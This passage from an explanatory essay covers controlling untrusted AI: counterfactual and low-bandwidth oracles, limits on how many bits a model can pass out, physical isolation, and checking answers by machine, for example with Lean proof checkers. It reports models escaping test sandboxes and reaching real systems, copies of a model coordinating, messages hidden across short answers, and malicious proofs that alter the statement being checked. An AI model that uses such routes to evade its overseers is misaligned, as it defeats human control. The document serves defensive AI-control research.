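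Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a toy problem, with a small neural network forecasting the profits of 26 fictional companies. Customers and investors reacted to published forecasts, so a company's actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$ after a forecast of 6. Trained only on hidden answers, the network learned to forecast profits without publication perfectly, so its error on published forecasts never went away. A network trained on the published outcomes would have settled on 10.5 for the same company, the only forecast that equals the profit it leads to ($0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$).

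### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a list that the staff have written and judged safe. They read every answer and act on it, observe what happens, and then reward the oracle. If the list holds the companies on a stock exchange and the staff want the best performer over the next week, they can use

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $|L|$ is the length of the list and $r(o)$ is the rank that the chosen company achieved. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0. The oracle would still prefer to escape, but no item on the list will get it out.

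A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so an answer chosen from 1,000 options carries at most about 10 bits. A hundred such answers can carry about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text at 8 bits each. That is enough for a web address and a password, so answers that are each harmless can together form a message that no one would have approved.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give a smaller example. Suppose the staff are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message and both benefit when someone reads it, even if each half comes from a list of safe answers.

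### Which questions fit

Both designs require the same three conditions. The oracle must optimize only for its reward in the current *episode*, meaning the single question it is answering. A score must be available by the end of that episode. Nothing may link one episode to another, including the oracle's memory, optimization for later rewards, or a second oracle working on the same problem.

Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered prizes for questions that stay within these limits. It gives the example of a funder choosing among a million research projects. Asking the oracle which project is best wouldn't work, because nobody would learn whether the answer was right. Instead, the funder can ask a low-bandwidth oracle to name a team, fund that team and another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if the named team has done better after a year. The judgement of which team did better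 can be entirely subjective.

| Question | Design | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should we fund? | Low-bandwidth | Yes, with a random team for comparison |
| Which posts will a research forum rate highest next month? | Counterfactual | Yes. If the answer is hidden, the forum carries on and a program compares the forecast with the real posts |
| What would a person answer, given help from the oracle on smaller questions? | Counterfactual | Doubtful, because the episodes are nested inside each other |
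| What message would we send back to ourselves from a week ahead? | Counterfactual | Only if no other oracle's forecast overlaps with it |
| Which global risk do people neglect, in under 100 words? | Low-bandwidth | No. There is no list, and no outcome to score |

In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong reported that the best uses of a counterfactual oracle were to forecast what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. The winning questions for the low-bandwidth oracle were about predicting crime and criticising plans.

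Armstrong also paid $150 to a contestant who found a flaw in asking the oracle for a message from a week ahead. The oracle forecasts what the staff would write in a world where its answer stayed hidden. If a hostile AI took over during that week, the oracle would accurately forecast the hostile AI's message, and the staff would read it. Worse, the people writing in that world might be using oracles of their own, so the message could have come down a chain from years ahead. The contestant at first concluded that nobody should use oracles able to give long answers. Another participant replied that staff could break the chain by using no oracles for a week whenever the draw hides a week-ahead forecast. The contestant accepted this as a big improvement, though a hostile AI that arises within that week could still get a message through.

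A contestant called sandfort combined the designs in a low-bandwidth oracle that the staff score only when its answer is hidden, which almost never happens. They could then run many of these oracles in a row, stopping at the first hidden answer, and usually collect as much information as a long reply would hold. This requires a very small probability of hiding each answer. At 1 in 100, a series of 100 questions finishes without interruption only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$), compared with about 90% at 1 in 1,000. The combination is no safer than an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle, as sandfort acknowledged, and the answers still add up to 1,000 bits.

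The laboratory's questions about nature and mathematics avoid much of the trouble with forecasts, because reading a forecast can move a share price but reading an answer can't change whether a theorem is true or how a protein folds. However, these answers are harder to score. If the draw hides the oracle's answer to an open problem, someone has to solve the problem without it, and staff who could do that would have little need for the oracle. The designs therefore suit questions that an experiment will settle within weeks much better than questions that have gone unsolved for decades.

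### Objections and replies

A forecast can cause the outcome it predicts, and more than one possible forecast may do so. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that people trust to forecast the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast comes true, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. An oracle that maximises its expected score will favour whichever forecast makes the world more predictable. Suppose announcing an 80% chance of some event would make the chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. The expected squared error is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ for the first announcement and $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$ for the second, so the oracle announces 80% whether or not the event is good for anyone. Rubi and Johannes point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which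 all humans are dead.

The counterfactual oracle overcomes this objection as long as it is the only one. If two companies each ask an oracle about the price of computer chips, each oracle makes its forecast on the assumption that its own answer stays hidden but people read the other's. Each adjusts to the other until both arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast. A single laboratory can cause the same problem by asking twice. If it rephrases a question and independent draws decide whether to hide each answer, then in 99 of every 100 cases where the first answer is hidden, somebody reads the second. The hidden answer is then rewarded for predicting events that the visible forecast can influence. Rubi and Johannes would prefer the oracle to predict what would happen in a world where no oracle can exist, but nobody knows how to train for that, because oracles can't be removed from the world at random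 to see what happens.

Another complaint about the counterfactual oracle is that it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. If it forecasts an epidemic and health officials respond by vaccinating everyone, the forecast will be wrong. This problem is less serious than it seems, because the forecast can still help officials prevent the epidemic, as long as the laboratory remembers that the forecast assumes nobody reads it. For the low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

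Coordination between copies is harder to dismiss. Switching the oracle off after each question removes its memory, but the next copy has the same weights and will reason the same way. A copy could take its own choice as evidence of what the others choose, without communicating with them. It might then give a slightly worse answer because, if every copy did so, they would all get easier questions or more freedom. Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces oracles that consider only what their own answer causes, but one that treats its choice as evidence about other copies would score just as well in training, so developers can't use the scores to distinguish the two.

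One reader of their essay objected that a system trained one question at a time is short-sighted by default. The reply was that this is more likely than not, but that nothing in the training pushes towards it and nobody can yet test for it. The same uncertainty arises throughout the subject. For example, an oracle trained on historical data has never seen a case in which its own forecast changed the outcome, so many different ways of choosing answers fit that data equally well. Some are safe, and others become dangerous the first time somebody acts on an answer. Random hiding narrows the possibilities, because any question may turn out to be a training question, but it constrains the oracle only when the oracle is trying to earn the reward.

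### What carries over to language models

Language models learn first to continue text and then, in reinforcement learning, to produce answers that a grader rates highly, so their aims don't come from a rule like $R = I_E \cdot S(F,o)$. If the grader is a person, or a model that persuasive answers can mislead, this training rewards persuasion, which the counterfactual oracle was designed to avoid. Telling such a model in its prompt that only hidden answers count wouldn't change what it has learned to pursue. Even training it on the right reward wouldn't guarantee that an untrusted model pursues that reward, since it may value something else and treat the reward as an obstacle.

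Training can still borrow one feature of the design by recording the correct answer before anyone reads the model's attempt and having a simple program compare the two. The model then gets no reward for being persuasive. Training on mathematics with known numerical answers already works this way. Staff can also set aside a random 1 in 100 forecasts and act as though they had never asked for them. This measures how accurate the model is when its forecasts have no influence, though staff would probably still miss a single well-chosen lie.

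The fixed list of answers carries over much better. A choice among four options conveys at most 2 bits, whatever the model's goals. But the laboratory loses the incentive for truthful answers that the reward provided in the original design, so a model whose goal is to waste a year of the laboratory's time can still pick the worst option.

Companies already sell this format for other reasons. OpenAI's *Decisions* guide describes an interface that checks a condition, selects from fixed options or scores an input against a rubric. According to Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), it returns "typed answers instead of generated text". The attraction for customers is speed. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as up to ten times as fast as the same model through the general interface. A laboratory can therefore adopt the format without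 inventing new technology.

This approach needs a policy for the model's reasoning. Current models may write thousands of words before settling on an option, and staff who read those words receive far more from the model than a narrow answer. They can leave the reasoning unread, but then they won't know why the model chose its answer. A compromise is to have a trusted model read the reasoning and raise a flag if something looks wrong. The untrusted model might fool the trusted one, but the flag gives the staff only one extra bit of information, provided that nobody later trains on the stored text.

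### Setting up the questions

The staff should set the answer format before they ask the question. They write the list of allowed answers themselves, or have a trusted model write it, and a simple program outside the untrusted model discards any answer that isn't on the list. A refusal also counts as an option, so a list of 1,000 answers has 1,001 options if the model is allowed to refuse. The model's response time can also carry information, which the staff can prevent by releasing all answers on a fixed schedule.

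They then need a limit on the total. The figures below are the most information each format can carry, assuming the model writes in tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, or about 16.6 bits per token.

| What the staff receive | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of four options | 2 bits |
| One of 1,000 options, or a whole number from 0 to 999 | About 10 bits |
| 100 choices from lists of 1,000 | About 1,000 bits |
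| A page of 500 tokens | About 8,300 bits |
| 14 million tokens, the length of Anthropic's 3-SAT output | About 230 million bits |

Ordinary prose uses only a small part of this capacity, which leaves room for hidden content. The budget should cover every copy of the model and everyone who queries it, since five teams that each receive 1,000 bits receive 5,000 in total. Nobody knows what total is safe. A bit count also doesn't measure the consequences of an answer. A wrong one-bit answer about whether a drug is safe to give to people can do great harm, so staff need a way to check answers to questions like that, however short they are.

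Earlier answers shouldn't determine later questions. Suppose the staff want the most promising of 1,000 compounds. They can number the compounds from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and fix ten yes-or-no questions beforehand, one for each digit of the best compound's number. If they instead used each question to halve the remaining candidates, the model's first answers would decide what they asked next. They put each question to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the others. The copies may still coordinate, but together they can only name a compound on the list or a number above 999, which the program discards. The staff have to judge whether every compound on the list is safe to work with, because the copies could name any of them.

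### Isolating the machine

These limits don't help if the model has another way out, and in 2026 two leading developers found that their models did. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, models taking part in hacking exercises had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

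The earliest of these incidents was in April, so the opening went unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed either. Anthropic concluded that it should have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them.

The models responded differently from one another to signs that their targets were real. The newest stopped, another convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, and the oldest recognised a real company and continued anyway. In July, Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. By September, the count had risen to four incidents, and Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their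 tasks recklessly. Whatever the reason for the behaviour, a laboratory that relies on telling the model it is offline has no protection when that is false.

OpenAI's next failure came during training. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent practising searches on a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had carried out further attacks on the system to look for others.

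On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for stricter rules, under which no frontier reinforcement learning run would continue without structured safety documentation. When OpenAI took its frontier training offline in October, it put several layers of isolation around the models and had its strongest models attack those layers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacking models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Communication across tasks matters for oracles because both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs assume that episodes can't communicate with each other.

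OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November a central system could stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is quick for an emergency stop, but a model writing 100 tokens a second could produce 3,500 tokens in that time, or up to about 58,000 bits. A laboratory with a limit of 1,000 bits has to enforce it at the output itself.

The laboratory has an easier task than either company, because the models that got out were agents that needed tools and some kind of network to do their work. A model that only picks options from a list needs neither. It can run on machines with no outside connection, receive its questions on physical media, and return each choice through a device that can transmit only the number of an option. Someone should still try to break the arrangement before the first question goes in, and again after every change to the equipment.

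## Checking answers by machine

A fixed list of answers limits what a model can convey, but the staff still can't tell from the list whether the model's answer is true. For some questions, they can easily find out through *verification*, which means checking an answer without trusting whoever produced it. Verification works best when checking an answer takes far less work than finding one.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

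Suppose the staff ask for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051. Finding them by hand might take dozens of trial divisions, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows whether they are correct, even if the source is untrusted. The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. Factoring a 300-digit number can take a large cluster of computers weeks, while a laptop can multiply the factors in far less than a second.

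The model can still return "nothing found", and multiplication can't show whether it searched. The model can also exploit careless wording. The question above didn't exclude 1, so "1 and 8,051" passes the check.

Even a very large matrix product can be checked with relatively little computation. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the usual way of multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, a billion in all. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test a claimed product with much less computation. To test whether the model's answer $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, the staff do the following:

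1. After the model has handed over $C$, they flip coins to fill a column $r$ with zeros and ones.
2. They compute $Br$, then $A(Br)$, and separately $Cr$.
3. If $A(Br) \neq Cr$, they reject $C$.

Multiplying a table by a column takes a million multiplications, so a round takes about three million. A correct $C$ always passes. If $C$ is wrong, $D = AB - C$ has a nonzero entry, say in row $i$ and column $j$. With the other coins fixed, changing the $j$-th coin from 0 to 1 changes the $i$-th entry of $Dr$ by the value of that nonzero entry, so the $i$-th entry can't be zero both times. At least one of the two settings therefore exposes the error, and each round misses it at most half the time. Twenty independent rounds take about 60 million multiplications, and the chance that they all miss the error is less than one in a million, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$.

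For a tiny example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

where the 51 should be 50. The column $(1,0)$ gives $(19,43)$ both ways and misses the error. The column $(0,1)$ gives $(22,50)$ one way and $(22,51)$ the other, and exposes it.

Random spot checks did badly against a model that falsifies one answer in many. With the computation those 20 rounds take, the staff could recompute 60,000 of the million entries, which would give them a 6% chance of finding a single false one. Freivalds' test finds it almost every time, because every entry in the table affects the comparison. The test needs exact arithmetic, since rounding could hide a small error, and the model mustn't have access to the coin flips in advance. If it did, it could produce a false table for which $Dr$ is zero.

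### Questioning a stronger prover

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized this kind of test as *program checking*. A checker receives a program $P$ and an input $x$, and may also run $P$ on other inputs. If $P$ is correct on every input, the checker must almost always accept. If $P(x)$ is wrong, it must almost always reject, whatever $P$ does elsewhere. Each check covers only the answer $P(x)$, and the laboratory needs this sort of safeguard against a model that gives many correct answers and then a false one.

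Their best-known example concerns two networks of dots joined by lines. The program has to decide whether they are the same network with the dots relabelled. If it answers "same", the checker can make it reveal the matching one dot at a time and then check that matching. If it answers "different", there is no matching to check, so the checker secretly picks one of the two networks by a coin flip, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled network is the same as the first one. If the two networks differ, a correct program always gives the answer that fits the coin flip. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network was picked, so the program's answer fits only half the time. After 20 such tests, a false "different" has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing them all.

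Blum and Kannan's $P$ is a fixed program that always answers a given question the same way, whereas a language model can adapt to what the checker has already asked. *Interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, allow for such adaptation. A weak *verifier* questions a *prover* with unlimited computing power. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. The coin-flip test meets this standard as long as the flips stay secret.

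Interactive proofs can even check a count that the verifier could never carry out. Suppose the claim is that exactly $K$ settings of $n$ switches satisfy some condition. The verifier first writes the condition as a polynomial $g$ that equals 1 on the settings that satisfy it and 0 on the others, so the claim becomes

$$K = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

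The prover sums over every variable except $x_1$ and sends the result, a polynomial $s(X)$ in one variable. The verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = K$, draws a random number $r_1$, and tells the prover to justify the value $s(r_1)$ in the same way, with $x_1$ fixed at $r_1$ and $x_2$ now left out of the sum. After $n$ rounds no variables are left to sum over, and the verifier computes $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ itself.

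If $K$ is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the first check. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so the false one almost always has the wrong value at a random $r_1$, and the prover must then prove another false claim. With 30 switches, degree 3 and random numbers drawn from a billion possibilities, the chance that the verifier accepts a false $K$ is at most $30 \times 3 / 10^9$, less than one in ten million, and the verifier evaluates $g$ once instead of a billion times.

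Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computation, and the question has to be stated in exact mathematical terms.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematical claims have no quick test like Freivalds', but a claim can come with a formal proof that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one a computer has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand, and the one for the Kepler conjecture, on packing spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem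 that AI had produced in 11 days.

In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks proofs. The tools that search for proofs can be large and unreliable because each must produce a complete proof for the kernel to check, so their bugs "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole", according to Lean's reference manual. An untrusted model can take the place of such a tool. Langley (2026) concludes in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, it matters in principle only that a proof exists, not what it contains.

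"Lean accepted it" can mean several things. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the current Lean Language Reference, describes checks of increasing strictness.

| Check | What it newly rules out | What the staff still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the blue double check marks beside the theorem in the editor | An unfinished proof of this theorem, and honest bugs in the proof-finding tools | The authors of every imported file, and the axioms those files declare |
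| List the axioms behind the theorem with `#print axioms` | Gaps and invented axioms anywhere in the files it depends on | The honesty of those authors |
| Replay the stored proofs with `lean4checker --fresh` | Theorems that someone slipped past the kernel | That nobody has corrupted the stored files, the computer or the meaning of the statement |
| Run `lake comparator --paranoid` against a statement written separately | Deliberately malicious proofs, and bugs that only some of the checkers share | The statement, the sandbox and a few other things discussed below |

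An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in the gap, and Lean provisionally treats the missing part as true. The check marks can appear even when a file the proof depends on contains a `sorry`, so the list of axioms matters. It should contain only the three standard ones: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

### Proofs from a possibly hostile author

The manual divides proof attempts into honest ones, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which go out of their way "to trick or mislead the user". It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class and recommends comparator for anything that might belong there. This recommendation applies even without evidence that a particular model is hostile. When Lean builds a proof, it runs any build-time programs the model put in the file, and those programs can do whatever the user's account allows. They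 could alter the statement on the staff's own disk so that Lean checks something easier.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes looking at Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. He put the code in a sandbox because it could in theory have deleted all his files. His computer soon ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic had lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

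Lean's *Comparator* tool takes the question and the answer in separate files. The staff write a *challenge* file that states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and a proof. According to its documentation, Comparator then proceeds as follows.

1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a walled-off environment with limited access to the rest of the computer.
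2. It exports the results as plain data, which can no longer run anything.
3. It compares the two statements, including every definition they depend on, so a solution that quietly redefines "prime" fails.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It passes the exported proof to the kernel.

With the `--paranoid` setting, several independently written kernels must accept the proof. The staff must not have built the solution on the same machine before the check, because the solution's code could already have tampered with the challenge.

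Even then, some assumptions remain, including that the sandbox holds. Sandboxes can fail, as they did when models escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Comparator's documentation includes a workaround for a known weakness in its sandboxing tool. A laboratory can reduce the risk by building the model's files on a machine it is prepared to wipe and moving only the exported data to a separate machine for checking.

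Lean's logic itself might be inconsistent, in which case it could prove anything, though that would be surprising. It was already known that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals (a kind of very large infinite set) is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that these two systems also prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of them.

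Bugs in the kernels are a more practical worry. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for changing one number into the next. Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof did not disprove the conjecture but exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel and an unrelated flaw in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had already fixed in the newest version. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a simplified example of the bug.

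Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival system, took this as evidence against relying on extra checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared using them to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first, and said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI specialising in security had helped find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. So extra checkers help, but only if the staff keep them all up to date.

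Lean's developers then built con-leche, a checker proved unable to accept a proof of a falsehood as long as the set theory behind it is consistent and the compiler works properly (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A translation into Rust, con-ron, guards against compiler faults, since two unrelated compilers are unlikely to have the same fault. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency under close human supervision. Breitner, who supervised the work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. That is reassuring about present models, but a laboratory that can't rule out deception would still need these checkers.

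### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Apart from a well-understood series of zeros at the negative even numbers, it says that every zero of the function lies on a single line:

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

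On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no paper. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

The certificate rests on four findings, which follow the questions that Buzzard had recommended asking about any Lean proof a week earlier.

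1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people built it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a lookalike. Volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools, comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, matched it with the theorem in Alpöge's code.
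4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other developers accepted it, working from exported data that no malicious code in the source files could reach.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit this proof. Publishing a statement that far ahead is about the best protection it can have.

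Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged most of the runs on the first day.

| Check | Result by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
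| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file, five of them after a rerun with a higher limit on computing steps |
| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted, in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche's comparison with the separate statement | All five theorems matched |

The other four theorems include the analogous result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Older copies of con-leche and con-ron stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they didn't support one construction in it. The communities list Lean's own kernel among the checkers that accepted the exported proof, but *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the kernel's slow run on the full export was still going on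 the morning of 22 November. The kernel had already accepted every file separately, so an unfinished run would weaken the certificate only slightly.

Alpöge's note dates the work from 6 October to 16 November, so finding the proof took about six weeks. The fastest checker verified it in just over three minutes.

Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Anthropic's AI both found the proof and helped to check it. This did no harm here, because many other people repeated the work and because independent developers wrote nanoda and lean4lean. A laboratory that distrusts its model shouldn't let that model, or a closely related one, run the checks and report the results.

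The certificate doesn't explain the proof. The code contains no comments. Maier reports that Alpöge hasn't mastered large parts of the argument and chose not to publish a prose version that ran past 250,000 pages. Sutherland, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), said much work remained to understand the details. A certificate also doesn't show that the model is honest elsewhere.

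Leaving a proof unread can limit how much information an untrusted model sends to people. The exported Riemann proof unpacks to 61.6 gigabytes, or nearly 500 billion bits, which is far over a limit of 1,000. But the staff could keep both the proof and the checkers on isolated machines and let out only the verdict. They would learn for certain that the theorem is true, and the model would have sent them one bit. The model could still choose which of their conjectures to prove, so every verdict counts towards the limit. To learn *why* a theorem is true, the staff would have to read what the model wrote, which would let it send them much more information.

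### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Buzzard gives, for example, a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

A misstated theorem that is false does limited damage, because nobody will be able to prove it, but one that is true and easy to prove is worse. For instance, if a theorem's conditions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them and the theorem holds automatically. A model could return a valid proof within seconds, and every checker would accept it.

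Carefully reading a short statement helps, but the statement may depend on many definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. By November, Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and considered the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the definitions were right. The proof's existence is some evidence, since most mistakes in the definitions would make the theorem false. It is much weaker evidence when an untrusted model has written both the definitions and the proof, because the model could fit one to the other. People, or a trusted model that people check, should write the challenge and everything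 it imports.

Comparator also allows a challenge to leave a definition for the model to fill in, which lets a model pass the check with a useless answer. Suppose the staff want to know whether a conjecture is true. They ask the model to choose a statement and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to it, expecting the statement to be "true" or "false". The model can instead answer with the conjecture and prove in one step that it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires someone to inspect every such answer. A simpler approach is to ask for a proof of the conjecture in one challenge and a proof of its negation in another.

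People often misjudge what has been proved, even when no one means to mislead them. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard estimates that in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

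Checking a formal proof doesn't check the text that accompanies it either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the written argument. An AI that translates a proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without mentioning it. The formal theorem holds, but the written proof may be wrong. If the untrusted model sends a paper with its Lean file, the staff can rely on the theorem in their own challenge and should treat the rest of the paper as unchecked.

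The same difficulty affects software. A laboratory can ask the model for a program together with a proof that it meets a *specification*, a formal description of what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain exactly the original items rules out that program. But a specification that covers only inputs and outputs still permits a program that takes a year to finish, or one whose running time reveals the data to anyone who measures it.

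Compiling adds its own risk because the proof is about the program as written in Lean, while the computer runs a translation of it. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that anyone who runs the compiled program has to trust two further translation steps and any hand-written replacements for parts of the Lean code.

Writing proofs used to be the slowest part of this work. Langley recalls that the engineers behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. If AI takes over the proofs, people can spend that time on the specification, where a mistake would help a hostile model most. Many of the laboratory's questions have no exact specification, so the staff need other methods for those.

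### The safe distillation theorem

Sometimes the staff can recognise a correct answer in any given case but can't write a rule that covers every case. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* (2025) proves that a weak human can still, in principle, get a usable program from an untrusted AI. The danger is that the AI could supply a program that works perfectly except on one hidden input, where its answer would be catastrophic, such as wrongly classifying an untried weapon design as safe to build.

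The theorem concerns a game.

1. Nature picks a function $g$, which gives the right answer to every input, and a random input $x^*$. The human knows neither.
2. The AI hands over a program $f$ that is supposed to compute $g$.
3. During a testing period, the human can read the code of $f$, look up $g$ on chosen inputs (by asking experts, for example) and question the AI.
4. The human then puts $f$ to use and can no longer look up $g$. For each input, the human decides whether to flag it as suspicious, after at most a short exchange with the AI.

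To win, the human must meet two conditions with high probability. If $f$ equals $g$ and the AI was honest throughout, the human may flag only a small share of inputs, because constant alarms would make the program useless. If $f(x^*)$ is wrong, the human must flag $x^*$. The AI has unlimited computing power, but the human must work in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input length. The theorem is that the human can win whenever $g$ belongs to a known family of polynomial-size programs and the inputs are long enough.

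The proof uses majority voting among programs too numerous to list. Suppose each program in the family has a description of 1,000 bits, so there are $2^{1000}$ candidates. The human looks up $g$ on $m$ random inputs and discards every candidate that gets any of them wrong. A candidate that is wrong on at least 0.1% of all inputs survives with probability at most $0.999^m$. With $m = 710{,}000$, the chance that even one such candidate survives is

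$$2^{1000} \times 0.999^{710{,}000} \approx e^{693 - 710} = e^{-17}$$

or less than one in ten million. The survivors almost certainly all agree with $g$ on more than 99.9% of inputs. It follows that a third or more of them can be wrong together on at most 0.3% of inputs. Everywhere else, more than two thirds of the survivors give the right answer.

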